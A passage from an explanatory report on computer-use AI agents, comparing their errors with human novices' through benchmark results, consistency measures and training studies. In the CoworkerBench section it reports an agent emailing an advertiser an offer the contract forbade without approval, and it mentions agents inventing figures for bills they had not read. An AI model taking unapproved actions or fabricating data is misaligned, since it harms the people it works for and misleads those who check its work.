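| Usable instructions | 3% → 38% | 8% → 23% | 18% → 41% |
| All four | 13% → 59% | 12% → 54% | 21% → 61% |

With all four changes, the agents also took only about half to two thirds as long to finish. The models had not changed, so the interface's design clearly accounted for many of their failures. The size of the effect is less certain for ordinary software, because the researchers wrote tasks that depended on the parts of the interface they had changed. Stronger agents might also gain less, since they would probably fail less often on the baseline version.

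When the screen showed its states more clearly, the share of attempts that failed through poor reasoning rose for all three agents, from 15% to 33% for Qwen3-VL. An AI judge sorted the failures by cause. Reasoning failures probably rose because agents that find the right button get far enough into the task to make planning mistakes.

The experiment does not show that the baseline tasks were easy for people, because no one measured people's success on them. Annotators compared six screenshots from each version, along with examples of how a user would complete the task. They mostly judged the two versions equal in appearance, layout, fluency and general usability. But it is hard to tell from screenshots whether a beginner would find the right control.

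Larger buttons, visible controls and step-by-step instructions would probably help many beginners too. Liu and colleagues compare current agents to novices because agents often explore an unfamiliar interface by trial and error. To help settle this, researchers could give both versions to people who have never used such a program. If the beginners improved as much as the agents, the baseline design would be hard for both. If only the agents improved, the difficulty would be specific to them.

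Another benchmark, *ComponentBench* (2026), tests agents on individual parts of interfaces. Its designers rated the difficulty of each task in advance. Six models working from screenshots passed an average of 83.0% of the easiest tasks and 49.5% of the hardest. In a harness called Browser-Use, the pass rate fell only from 92.8% on the easiest tasks to 80.4% on the hardest. Of the seven kinds of difficulty rated, the need for precision correlated most strongly with failure for the screenshot models (0.41), followed by the difficulty of hitting the target (0.36). The designers' ratings were broadly right for agents, but the reported results include no human attempts, so they don't show whether the ratings were also right for people.

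### Whether longer tasks are harder for both

The best-known evidence that people and agents tend to find the same tasks hard concerns task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take people. Results on *OSWorld 2.0* partly follow this pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of workflows estimated to take people under 45 minutes, while no model in that comparison completed any estimated to take more than 163 minutes.

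Length can predict failure even if people and agents have trouble with entirely different things, because a longer task offers more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal error in every ten minutes' worth of human work. It would complete a half-hour task 86% of the time and a two-hour task 54% of the time:

0.95³ ≈ 0.86 and 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

The same result would follow whether agents failed by forgetting attachments, a mistake people would recognise, or by clicking on a window that had already moved. A correlation with human time therefore helps predict how often an agent will fail, but it is weak evidence that the agent fails in the same way people do.

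Short tasks are where the prediction works least well. Yuan and colleagues divided the *OSWorld 2.0* workflows by estimated human time and by the average partial score of five models:

| Estimated human time | Share of workflows that were hard for agents (average score below 0.3) |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Only 11.1% of the workflows in the shortest group were easy for agents, meaning an average score above 0.7. The group may have as few as nine workflows, since 11.1% is one in nine and 44.4% is four in nine. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to demands that people barely notice, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking by eye whether an edited video looks right. The time estimates are for skilled users, so beginners might rank the workflows differently.

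The cross-platform results are another reason not to rely on human time alone to judge how hard a task is for an agent. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, people took about three and a half minutes per task on both Linux and iOS, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.4% of the Linux tasks and 41.7% of the iOS tasks.

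## When the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of the 48 iOS tasks, a success rate of 41.7%. It might solve the same 20 every time, which would suggest that it lacks some knowledge the other 28 require. Or it might have slightly less than an even chance on each of the 48, which would look more like noise, as if it could do all the tasks but none of them reliably. Researchers can't tell which is true from one run per task, so they have to run the same agent on the same tasks several times.

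### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs, 56 include only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Only two runs failed, so every choice of three includes at least one success, and pass@3 is 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

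Two agents can have the same 50% success rate but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0.5. If the other solves each task half the time, its pass@3 is 0.875 and its pass^3 is 0.125.

The cause of a failure can remain uncertain even after repeated runs. An agent that doesn't know where a setting is may find it by luck in some runs, so missing knowledge can produce mixed results. An agent can also fail a task every time because the checking script is wrong.

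### Most failures on OSWorld recur

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran several agents repeatedly on OSWorld. GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On the other 42% or so that it solved at least once, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Those results are unreliable but far from random. When run three times on each task, the same agent succeeded 57.6% of the time. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded ten times in a row on only 0.4% of them.

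Claude Sonnet 4.6 was steadier. It succeeded in 70.2% of runs and solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three. If all tasks had been equally uncertain, the second figure would have been much lower:

0.702³ ≈ 0.346

The paper's figures also allow an estimate of how often a failure recurs, though the paper does not give one. By this estimate, after Claude failed a task once, a second run would fail between 70% and 85% of the time, compared with 30% if every task had the same chance of failure. Claude solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs. If *a* is the share it solved in exactly one run and *b* the share it solved in exactly two, its average success rate is (*a* + 2*b* + 3 × 0.612) / 3 = 0.702, so *a* + 2*b* = 0.27. Claude therefore had mixed results on between 13.5% of the tasks (if *a* is zero) and 27% (if *b* is zero). Any two runs of a task both fail 25.3% of the time in the first case and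 20.8% in the second. Dividing these by the overall failure rate of 29.8% gives 85% and 70%.

Most of Claude's failures were on the same tasks each time, as they would be if it lacked particular pieces of knowledge. But some of these tasks were faulty. One asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, while its checker accepted only a document with exactly three entries, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail every time. The audit by Dong and colleagues also found faults like this in OSWorld, and such faults tend to affect every run.

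Running a task three times can also fail to reveal inconsistency. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will pass all three runs 73% of the time and look completely reliable on it.

### Why identical runs diverge

Part of the variation comes from how language models generate text. A model usually picks each word or word fragment partly at random, favoring more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely option.

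Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero for three smaller models and made the results independent of how the server grouped requests. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models remained inconsistent. OpenCUA, for instance, succeeded in 25.9% of single runs but solved only 18.0% of the tasks in all three.

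The computer also differs slightly from run to run. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that even freshly reset machines show different clocks, notifications and web content. A window may load a little later or a different field may be active, and then the same click has a different effect. Because each new screenshot influences the agent's next action, small differences can grow. In one example, two runs were the same for four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

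Yang and colleagues ran six models on OSWorld three times each. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks got both a zero and a positive score. The share for GPT-5 was 12.4%, while its results in the other study, with the same harness, imply mixed outcomes on at least 18% of tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues allowed only 15 steps per run and counted partial credit as a positive score.

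To see whether appearance matters, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and the position of the dock, the bar that holds the program icons. None of this affected what the programs did. They then combined one run on the ordinary desktop with two on altered ones. The share of tasks Claude solved in all three fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. The study did not test people on the altered desktops. A beginner who has memorised that the icons are on the left might also have trouble when they move to the bottom, but probably not with a new wallpaper.

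### Unclear instructions and changing plans

An agent can also fail because it interprets an ambiguous instruction differently from the person who wrote the checker. One OSWorld task is to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the checker tested for a change to the whole program. Another task is to add a note to a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the checker tested for text in the speaker notes. An experienced person could have made either choice.

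To test how much this matters, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite every instruction to include what the checker required, without turning it into a list of steps. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and five made it trivial.

Two further tests kept the original instructions and gave the agent up to five more tries after a failure. In one, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, it also received an explanation of what was wrong, generated by an AI model playing the user. Each cell below gives the success rate on one run, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

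| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Retries after "you failed" | 64.5%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 66.8% | 62.3%, 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 73.0%, 63.2% | 77.4%, 70.6% | 72.7%, 63.4% |

Clearer instructions raised every agent's success rate but did not always make its results more consistent. The gap between the two figures in a cell is a rough measure of variation between runs. Claude's gap narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8 percentage points and GPT-5's only from 12.2 to 10.5, while Kimi's widened from 15.1 to 17.3. Much of the benefit therefore came from tasks the agents had regularly failed, some of them because the original instructions left out what the checker required.

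The retries also suggest that many failures are not just bad luck. When Claude learned only that it had failed, up to five more tries raised its success rate by just three points. Specific feedback helped more, but the simulated user knew what the checker tested and sometimes revealed more than a real user could. One task was to turn off the setting "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did so, and the simulated user then told it to set "idle-delay" to 0, though few office workers would know that this separate value exists.

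Agents may also succeed in one run and fail in another because they choose different plans. Three smaller models did not consistently do better than usual when they had to reuse a plan written at the start, with the temperature set to zero. Plans based on earlier attempts worked better for some models. An AI model compared successful and failed runs of each task and listed things to do and avoid, and the agent then tried the task again. After two rounds, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi.

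Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the advice was incomplete because Claude often works by writing code, and the effects of code may not appear in the screenshots used to compare runs. The advice also depended on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, and an agent in an office would often have to find that out from its user.

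### Newer agents in a simulated office

The models in the OSWorld study are no longer the strongest, but newer ones are also inconsistent. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks, each lasting one working day in a simulated organisation where other AI models play the agents' colleagues. The agents use email, chat, calendars and files through software tools rather than a screen, so misplaced clicks cannot explain their failures.

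The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, had three graded runs on 94 of the tasks. It solved 47 of these (50.0%) in every run, 32 in only one or two runs, and 15 in none, so it solved 84.0% at least once.

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and an advertiser loses its slot. A contract in the agent's files says it must not offer a replacement before the sales manager has agreed in writing. In one run the agent did everything correctly. In the other two it rearranged the schedule and informed everyone, but also emailed the advertiser an offer of a new slot without approval. A rerun would not undo the harm, because the advertiser has already read the email. In 16 of the 32 tasks with mixed results, at least one failed run included something the agent was not allowed to do.

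Three features of the benchmark probably increase the inconsistency. An agent must pass every check in a task, and tasks have between five and six checks on average, so one oversight fails the whole task. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. The simulated colleagues mostly choose their own words, so the agent does not face exactly the same task each time. The grading is unlikely to explain much of the variation, since the AI judge gave the same verdict on 98.1% of runs when it graded them repeatedly.

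Here too, failures cluster on particular tasks. Astra succeeded on 68.2% of single runs and solved 50% of the tasks three times in a row. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the second figure would have been about 32%.

### Measuring consistency apart from success

pass^k combines two things, because it rises when an agent becomes more consistent and also when it simply becomes better. Other measures try to separate them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate outcome consistency from the share of runs *p* in which an agent solves a task:

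outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that solves a task in four of five runs gets 0.36. Because an agent that always fails scores 1, the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still average 0.2 over five runs, because it would sometimes get four successes and one failure, or another uneven split, by chance.

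Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, which contains general assistant tasks such as finding information on the web and working with files, and another that simulates customer service. All the models had low outcome consistency, which measures whether a model gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

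Another measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found values between 0.304 and 0.774 on GAIA, depending on the model. The OSWorld figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply a value between 0.57 and 0.78, so differences between tasks account for more than half of the variation in its results.

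### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Statisticians divide a forecaster's errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one forecast to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this to AI models. One of their tests uses SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software and a set of small automatic checks shows whether the repair works. If an agent passes a check in a share *y* of its runs, its error on that check divides as follows:

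1 − *y* = (1 − *y*)² + *y*(1 − *y*)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Suppose an agent passes one check in 24 of 30 runs. Its error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance. If it never passes a second check, its error on that check is 1, all of it squared bias. Variance therefore makes up 0.16 of the total error of 1.2 across both checks, or about 13%.

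The two agents that each succeed half the time show how the measures differ:

| Measure | Solves the same half every time | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass^3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Share of error from variance | 0 | 0.5 |

The second agent's share is only 0.5, although its results are as unpredictable as possible. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, this share equals the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if repeated. On OSWorld, that chance was between 15% and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so by this measure most of its error was bias.

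Hägele and colleagues found that variance makes up a larger share of the error when models reason for longer or take more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, which could explain the result, so they also compared runs of the same task, splitting each SWE-bench task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer runs were less consistent with one another than the shorter ones, though the two groups had similar average scores.

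Bigger models did not reliably solve the problem. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance made up the same share of their error or a larger one, though the trend was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, but an agent usually can't do this at a computer, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

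None of these experiments involved operating a screen, and the models date from 2025. If the pattern also holds for computer-use agents, they are less consistent over an hour of work than OSWorld's two-minute tasks suggest.

An agent's results can vary widely between runs without the agent acting at random within a run. If it interprets "note" as a comment in half its runs and as speaker notes in the other half, it may carry out both plans perfectly, and the results vary because of that one early choice.

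### How consistent people are

People also fail at things they have done correctly before. Slips are errors of this kind, and the players in Byrne and Bovair's experiments forgot the last step in some rounds but not in others. Inconsistency alone therefore does not distinguish agents from people. The comparison depends on how much each varies on the same kind of work.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, measured people's consistency on questions about everyday events. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the participant has to decide whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The soup should get colder, since it isn't on the stove. The 142 participants answered 71% of such questions correctly.

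To test whether the errors were lapses of attention, the researchers gave a second group of 70 people some questions twice in the same session. The correlation between people's accuracy the first and second time was 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The odds of a wrong answer the second time were about 3.8 times as high if the first answer was wrong. Some people also gave reasons for their wrong answers. Guessing and inattention therefore can't explain all the errors, although people changed some of their answers. They may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they would be a week later.

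For results that are either right or wrong, the intraclass correlation is also the correlation between two runs, so the human figure of 0.60 is close to the lower end of the range for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld. This coincidence has limited value, because choosing between two words is very different from editing a spreadsheet. The correlation also depends on the mix of questions. Almost anyone will get similar results twice on a test with some very easy and some very hard items.

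People's answers also changed with details that should not have mattered. 79% correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. The language models in the study were sensitive to similar details and often made errors on the same kinds of question as people. The strongest models made fewer errors than people and resembled them less. So an agent that completes one task and fails a nearly identical one may be behaving as people sometimes do.

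Repeating computer tasks is harder with people than with agents. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do some of the agents' simulated workdays. Participants without an AI assistant fully passed only 6.2% of them, but they were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real time. These results give a rough lower limit on how well people do, but provide little evidence about whether the same person would succeed one day and fail the next.

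People also learn from repeating a task. A beginner who fails twice to make a chart and then succeeds three times has probably learned how to do it. The same five results from an agent are probably just random variation, because each run normally starts with the same model, a freshly reset machine and no memory of earlier attempts. pass^3 is 0.1 for both, since it ignores the order of the results. A fairer comparison would give people several versions of a task, equally hard but different in their details, and count only the attempts made after practice had stopped improving their results.

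## Whether novice-like errors show a gap that training can close

Someone who watches an agent fail to find a menu, as a beginner might, may expect it to improve as a beginner would. This expectation rests on two premises:

1. Agents make the errors that novices make.
2. Novices' errors yield to instruction and practice.

Novice-like errors don't by themselves show that instruction and practice would help agents, because the same error can have different causes. A near-sighted office worker and a beginner may both click the wrong icon, but lessons will help only the beginner. Expecting training to reduce agents' errors because it reduces novices' errors also assumes that agents learn from the kinds of help that work for novices.

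Agents recover slowly from errors and miss controls buried in unfamiliar menus, as inexperienced people do. But they also click where a moving window used to be, or stop work once they have found the right file, and beginners don't typically make either error. The argument that novice-like errors show a gap training can close therefore applies, at best, to some of the agents' failures.

### What beginners learn from their errors

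Practice does not remove every error novices make. The experts in the German offices differed from novices mainly in knowing the software and recovering quickly from errors, so instruction should help most with those two things.

Michael Frese, one of the psychologists who studied error handling in those offices, helped develop training that lets learners make errors and encourages them to learn from their mistakes. Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues tested it in 2003 on 87 students at a German university and reported the results in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*. The students varied widely in computer experience, but none had used Excel before.

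Each student read three short manuals and then practised alone for 45 minutes on the same tasks, such as entering data, copying cells and calculating sales. The researchers assigned 29 students at random to each of three conditions:

- **Errors with encouragement:** students had to find their own solutions. A poster beside the screen carried statements such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"
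- **Errors without encouragement:** students also had to find their own solutions, but had no poster and no advice about errors.
- **Error avoidance:** students followed written instructions step by step. If one of them still pressed a wrong key, the experimenter corrected it at once, without explanation.

All students took a test straight after the training and a harder one about a week later, with no manuals or help. The second test included calculations with complicated if-then conditions, which the training had not covered. Raters watched video recordings and counted the small steps each student completed correctly.

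| Average score | Errors with encouragement | Errors without encouragement | Error avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, medium tasks | 8.72 | 6.52 | 5.59 |
| Same day, difficult tasks | 2.85 | 1.86 | 1.24 |
| A week later, medium tasks | 5.28 | 3.62 | 3.31 |
| A week later, difficult tasks | 3.48 | 2.10 | 1.62 |

Students who had made errors with encouragement did significantly better than both other groups on all four measures. The other two groups did not differ significantly, so making errors was not enough by itself. Heimbeck and colleagues suggest that errors show learners where they have misunderstood the program, but that frustration takes up attention they need to work out what went wrong. On easy tasks, the three groups did about equally well.

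Other experiments had more mixed results. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants, most of whom were learning software. The average benefit of encouraging errors was 0.44, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation). It was 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution, but only 0.20 on tasks similar to those in the training. Step-by-step guidance worked better than encouraging errors in a study of learning to search a database (*d* = −0.75), as did instructions to avoid errors in a study of a decision-making task (*d* = −0.50).

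Results during practice can also mislead trainers about which method better prepares learners for new tasks. In one experiment in *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, learners who avoided errors did better during the training but worse on new tasks afterwards.

None of the 24 studies had an untrained control group, so they show which training works better but not how much of a novice's gap training closes. Still, Heimbeck's students could do calculations and draw diagrams in Excel after less than an hour's practice. It is reasonable to assume that training can correct the errors novices make because they don't know the program.

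### Where an agent keeps what it learns

The students kept what they had learned for a week without anyone arranging it, but an agent normally starts each run afresh. For agents, "learning" can refer to three different processes:

- **Learning within a task:** the agent uses an error message or a failed click to choose a better action. The lesson lasts until the run ends.
- **Learning from stored experience:** the harness saves notes from earlier runs and adds them to the model's input in later ones.
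- **Retraining:** developers use recorded attempts to change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

A human novice learns without help, both within a task and from past experience. Agents learn only a little within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gained little from retries on OSWorld when the only feedback was that it had failed. Someone has to build agents a store of notes from past runs, and the notes don't always help. Advice that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues drew from earlier runs made GPT-5 more consistent but at first made Claude less consistent.

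Worked procedures help more. An agent that had made up figures for bills it hadn't read filled in the spreadsheet correctly once it had a description of how a person did the task. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, building usable procedures into the program raised success rates, and clearer instructions raised them on OSWorld. Agents do respond to this kind of help, which a novice might also get, but these experiments don't show that they could later do the task without it.

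A list of shortcuts requires more from the learner. Heimbeck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people learned a word processor from little more than a list of commands. They tried things out, made many errors, and later did better on medium and difficult tasks than people who had followed detailed instructions. Such a list would probably have helped less with the Qwen model that kept pressing Alt+Tab in the Windows recordings, because it was already using a real shortcut. It needed to infer from the unchanged screen that the shortcut was wrong for the situation.

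An agent can also get help from a second model. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a small model to check each action before the agent carries it out. This critic receives the screenshot with a mark where the click would land. If it judges the action wrong, it explains why, and the agent can revise the action. The critic also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved.

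Lee and colleagues tested the critic with two agents on web, phone and Windows tasks. It raised the average success rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 41.4% to 50.4% and that of Qwen3-VL-32B from 31.0% to 38.3%. Poor advice from a critic that other researchers had trained for phone apps lowered Gemini's average to 36.1%.

The critic checks the agent's work much as a colleague might check a beginner's. A beginner eventually needs less of this help, but the agent's weights don't change, so without the critic it performs as it did before. Developers have to retrain the model if a lesson is to last without notes or a helper.

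### Training on an agent's own errors

The most direct evidence on retraining comes from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces GUI-RobustEval, a test of how well agents recover from errors, and RoTS, a method for producing training data from agents' own failures. The researchers all work for Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models they trained.

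To build the test, human experts reviewed about 1,500 failed attempts by 12 agents at OSWorld tasks. They located the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated errors before it. In one attempt, the agent had to export a slide under the name "res.png". It chose the right format but selected "Save" without typing the name.

The test replays the recorded actions through the wrong one, then up to five more. A different agent then takes over, with the recorded actions as its history, and has to finish the task. Across 1,216 cases, the test measures how often the agent recognises the error in its first reasoning after taking over, and how often it completes the task.

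Recovery became harder as more steps followed the error. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of the tasks when one step followed the error and 33.5% when five did. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 16.5% to 11.2%.

Noticing an error was not enough to fix it. GPT-5.1 recognised 33.9% of the errors alone and 34.6% when a small model called Jedi located on-screen targets for it. But with one step after the error, it completed 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi. Explaining the error to GPT-5.1, as a teacher might to a beginner, would probably have achieved less than helping it click accurately.

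Bu and colleagues also sorted the original errors into 11 types, seven of which are in the table. A single attempt could have more than one type of error.

| What first went wrong | Times assigned | Average success after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control | 64 | 43.1% |
| Choosing the right control but missing it | 105 | 35.2% |
| Leaving out a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Not knowing the program or subject | 31 | 22.9% |
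| Misunderstanding the task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Working on the wrong file, cells or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Not realising that the task was finished or impossible | 13 | 11.1% |

Missing knowledge best fits the skill-gap explanation, but it was one of the less common labels. Some other error types may also involve it, such as using a keyboard shortcut that cannot have the intended effect. Still, many of the errors did not come from the kind of unfamiliarity with the software that a beginner has.

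RoTS produces training data by having an agent attempt a task repeatedly. The first four attempts form a tree, because several can share the same opening steps before they branch. The system then adds up to two new attempts in each of 32 rounds. One uncovers new errors by starting from a point on a successful branch where the agent seems likely to go wrong. The other produces examples of recovery by starting from an error on a failed branch, with written advice based on neighbouring attempts.

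To choose a point on a successful branch, the system calculates a fragility score:

fragility = (1 − *r*) + *c* × √(ln(*P* + 1) / (*V* + 1))

Here *r* is the share of the agent's proposed next actions that a critic model accepts. *V* is the number of times the system has explored from this point, *P* is the number of times it has explored from the previous point, and *c* sets the weight given to points it has rarely explored from. If the critic accepts one of four proposed actions, the first part of the score is 0.75. If it accepts all four, the first part is zero, and the system will return to that point only if it has rarely explored from it.

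The final training set had 800,000 single steps, a tenth of which showed the agent reflecting on an error. Training on it raised the OSWorld success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 3.9% to 47.4%. The share of tasks solved in all four runs rose from 0.7% to 33.8%. The trained model also outperformed Qwen3-VL-Plus (35.2%), the strongest of the three models whose attempts supplied the data.

Agents can therefore learn from their errors through retraining, but they had far more practice than a beginner would. The system made at least 1.36 million attempts (68 at each of 20,000 tasks), while Heimbeck's students had 45 minutes. The students also chose what to try next, whereas the agents depended on other models to find their errors, write advice and select the steps worth learning from.

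### Human errors as teaching material

If agents made the same errors as people, examples of people correcting themselves should be good training data for agents. Bu and colleagues compared such examples with corrections of agents' errors. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of 100,000 steps each. Three of the sets each included 10,000 correction steps. The human steps came from AgentNet, a public collection of demonstrations.

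| Training data | Noticed the error | Completed the task after an error | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps, no corrections | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human steps and corrections of human errors | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human steps and corrections of agents' errors | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| Agents' steps and corrections of agents' errors | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Adding corrections of human errors to the training data made little difference, and the gain of 0.8 points on OSWorld could be chance. Adding the same number of corrections of agents' errors raised the recovery rate from 10.4% to 19.5%. These results count against the premise that agents make the same kinds of errors as people, but they support the claim that training can correct agents' errors.

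Bu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how human and agent errors differ. Most of the human errors were simple and showed immediately, such as a missed click. Agents more often misread the situation or planned badly, and the problem became visible only several steps later. Training on people's quick corrections therefore gives a model few examples of going back over a long sequence of steps.

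The comparison has two weaknesses. People recording demonstrations try to show the right way to do a task, so their errors may differ from those of real beginners, whose wrong plans might also take several steps to become apparent. The corrections also differed in more than who had made the error, because the agents' recoveries drew on written advice from an AI model. A fairer test would use recordings of beginners who get into the same kind of trouble and receive the same advice.

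Practice in correcting errors helped most when 10% of the training steps involved reflection. At 30%, the model's success rate on OSWorld was lower than with none. Even the final models sometimes wasted steps rechecking work that was fine. All these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about which training examples help than about how far training can go.

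### How failures changed between 2024 and 2026

Two years of progress on OSWorld provide a rougher test of the optimistic argument. *OSWorld*, which introduced the benchmark, attributed agents' failures mainly to poor grounding and not knowing how to operate the programs. By 2026, the failure analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* put more weight on agents losing track of conditions, missing messages, guessing and not checking their work. Agents seem to have got over their beginners' errors first and then run into other problems.

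Errors of grounding and knowledge became rarer on the original tasks. The best agent failed 87.8% of them in 2024 and 9.8% in August 2026. Even if only half of the 2024 failures came from grounding or missing knowledge, these errors caused failure on about 44% of the tasks then and can cause failure on at most 9.8% now. Repairs to faulty tasks account for some of the improvement, but hardly for most of it.

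It is harder to say whether these errors faded first, because the two lists of failures come from very different tasks. An agent has little chance to forget a condition in a task that takes a person two minutes, and an agent that cannot find the "Save" button seldom gets far enough to overlook a message that arrives an hour later. Agents in 2024 may have been just as bad at keeping track of long tasks, but they failed too early for anyone to see it.

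Agents still make knowledge errors, but now in more specialised work. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, agents had to rebuild a support bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. They read the dimensions but produced a plausible part with the wrong geometry. In a video-editing task, they worked out the edit from still frames and missed the timing of the transitions. A person new to engineering or film editing might fail in similar ways.

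Poor grounding persists too, particularly outside familiar office software. In Shen and colleagues' November 2026 tests, clicking a control near the right one and misreading dense documents or diagrams were still among the most frequent errors. Their list of errors covers nine models, including one that solved only about 1% of the tasks, so it may not describe the strongest agents well. But even the strongest agents did much worse on iOS than on Linux, where they had probably had more training. This would be expected if training closes gaps mainly in the kinds of software it covers.

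Grounding is also a good test of whether training can remove only human-like errors. Some grounding errors are ones a person might make, such as choosing the wrong icon, while others, such as clicking far away from a clearly labelled button, are not. Models used to make grounding errors often, but newer ones locate targets much better, as OpenAI's rising ScreenSpot-Pro scores show. However, the older and newer models differ in more than their training on screenshots, and the scores count human-like misses and stranger ones together. A better test would measure how often a model makes one odd error, such as Qwen's use of full-desktop coordinates in an enlarged view, before and after training. Still, the improvement and the results of Bu and colleagues together make it unlikely that only human-like errors are trainable.

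Training may not be the right remedy for some of the remaining errors. An agent that clicks where a pop-up used to be has often interpreted the screenshot correctly, but the page changed before it clicked. Developers could shorten the delay between screenshot and click by using a faster model or a different harness.

Other errors are hard to train away because the training process may not detect them. RoTS used an AI judge to decide whether an attempt had succeeded, and the judge agreed with human experts about 90% of the time. Such a judge can easily spot a missing file, but a plausible figure that the agent invented is much harder to catch. If the judge accepts the figure, the attempt can become a training example for the next model. A human trainee's invented figure may also go unnoticed until someone compares it with the original bill.

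## Whether strange errors show shallow competence

A manager who catches a trainee inventing the figures for one bill will probably recheck the bills the trainee seemed to copy correctly. Sceptics about AI take a similar view of agents' stranger errors. If an agent fails in ways that no competent person would, they argue, it probably didn't understand the work when it succeeded either. Written out, the argument is:

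1. People who grasp a task fail at it only in certain ways, for example through slips, forgotten steps or not knowing a particular program.
2. Agents fail in other ways as well.
3. Therefore agents' successes do not come from grasping the task.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't apply to every success. An agent could understand spreadsheets and still succeed at video editing only by following familiar patterns. The argument is more plausible when the strange errors and the successes occur in the same kind of work.

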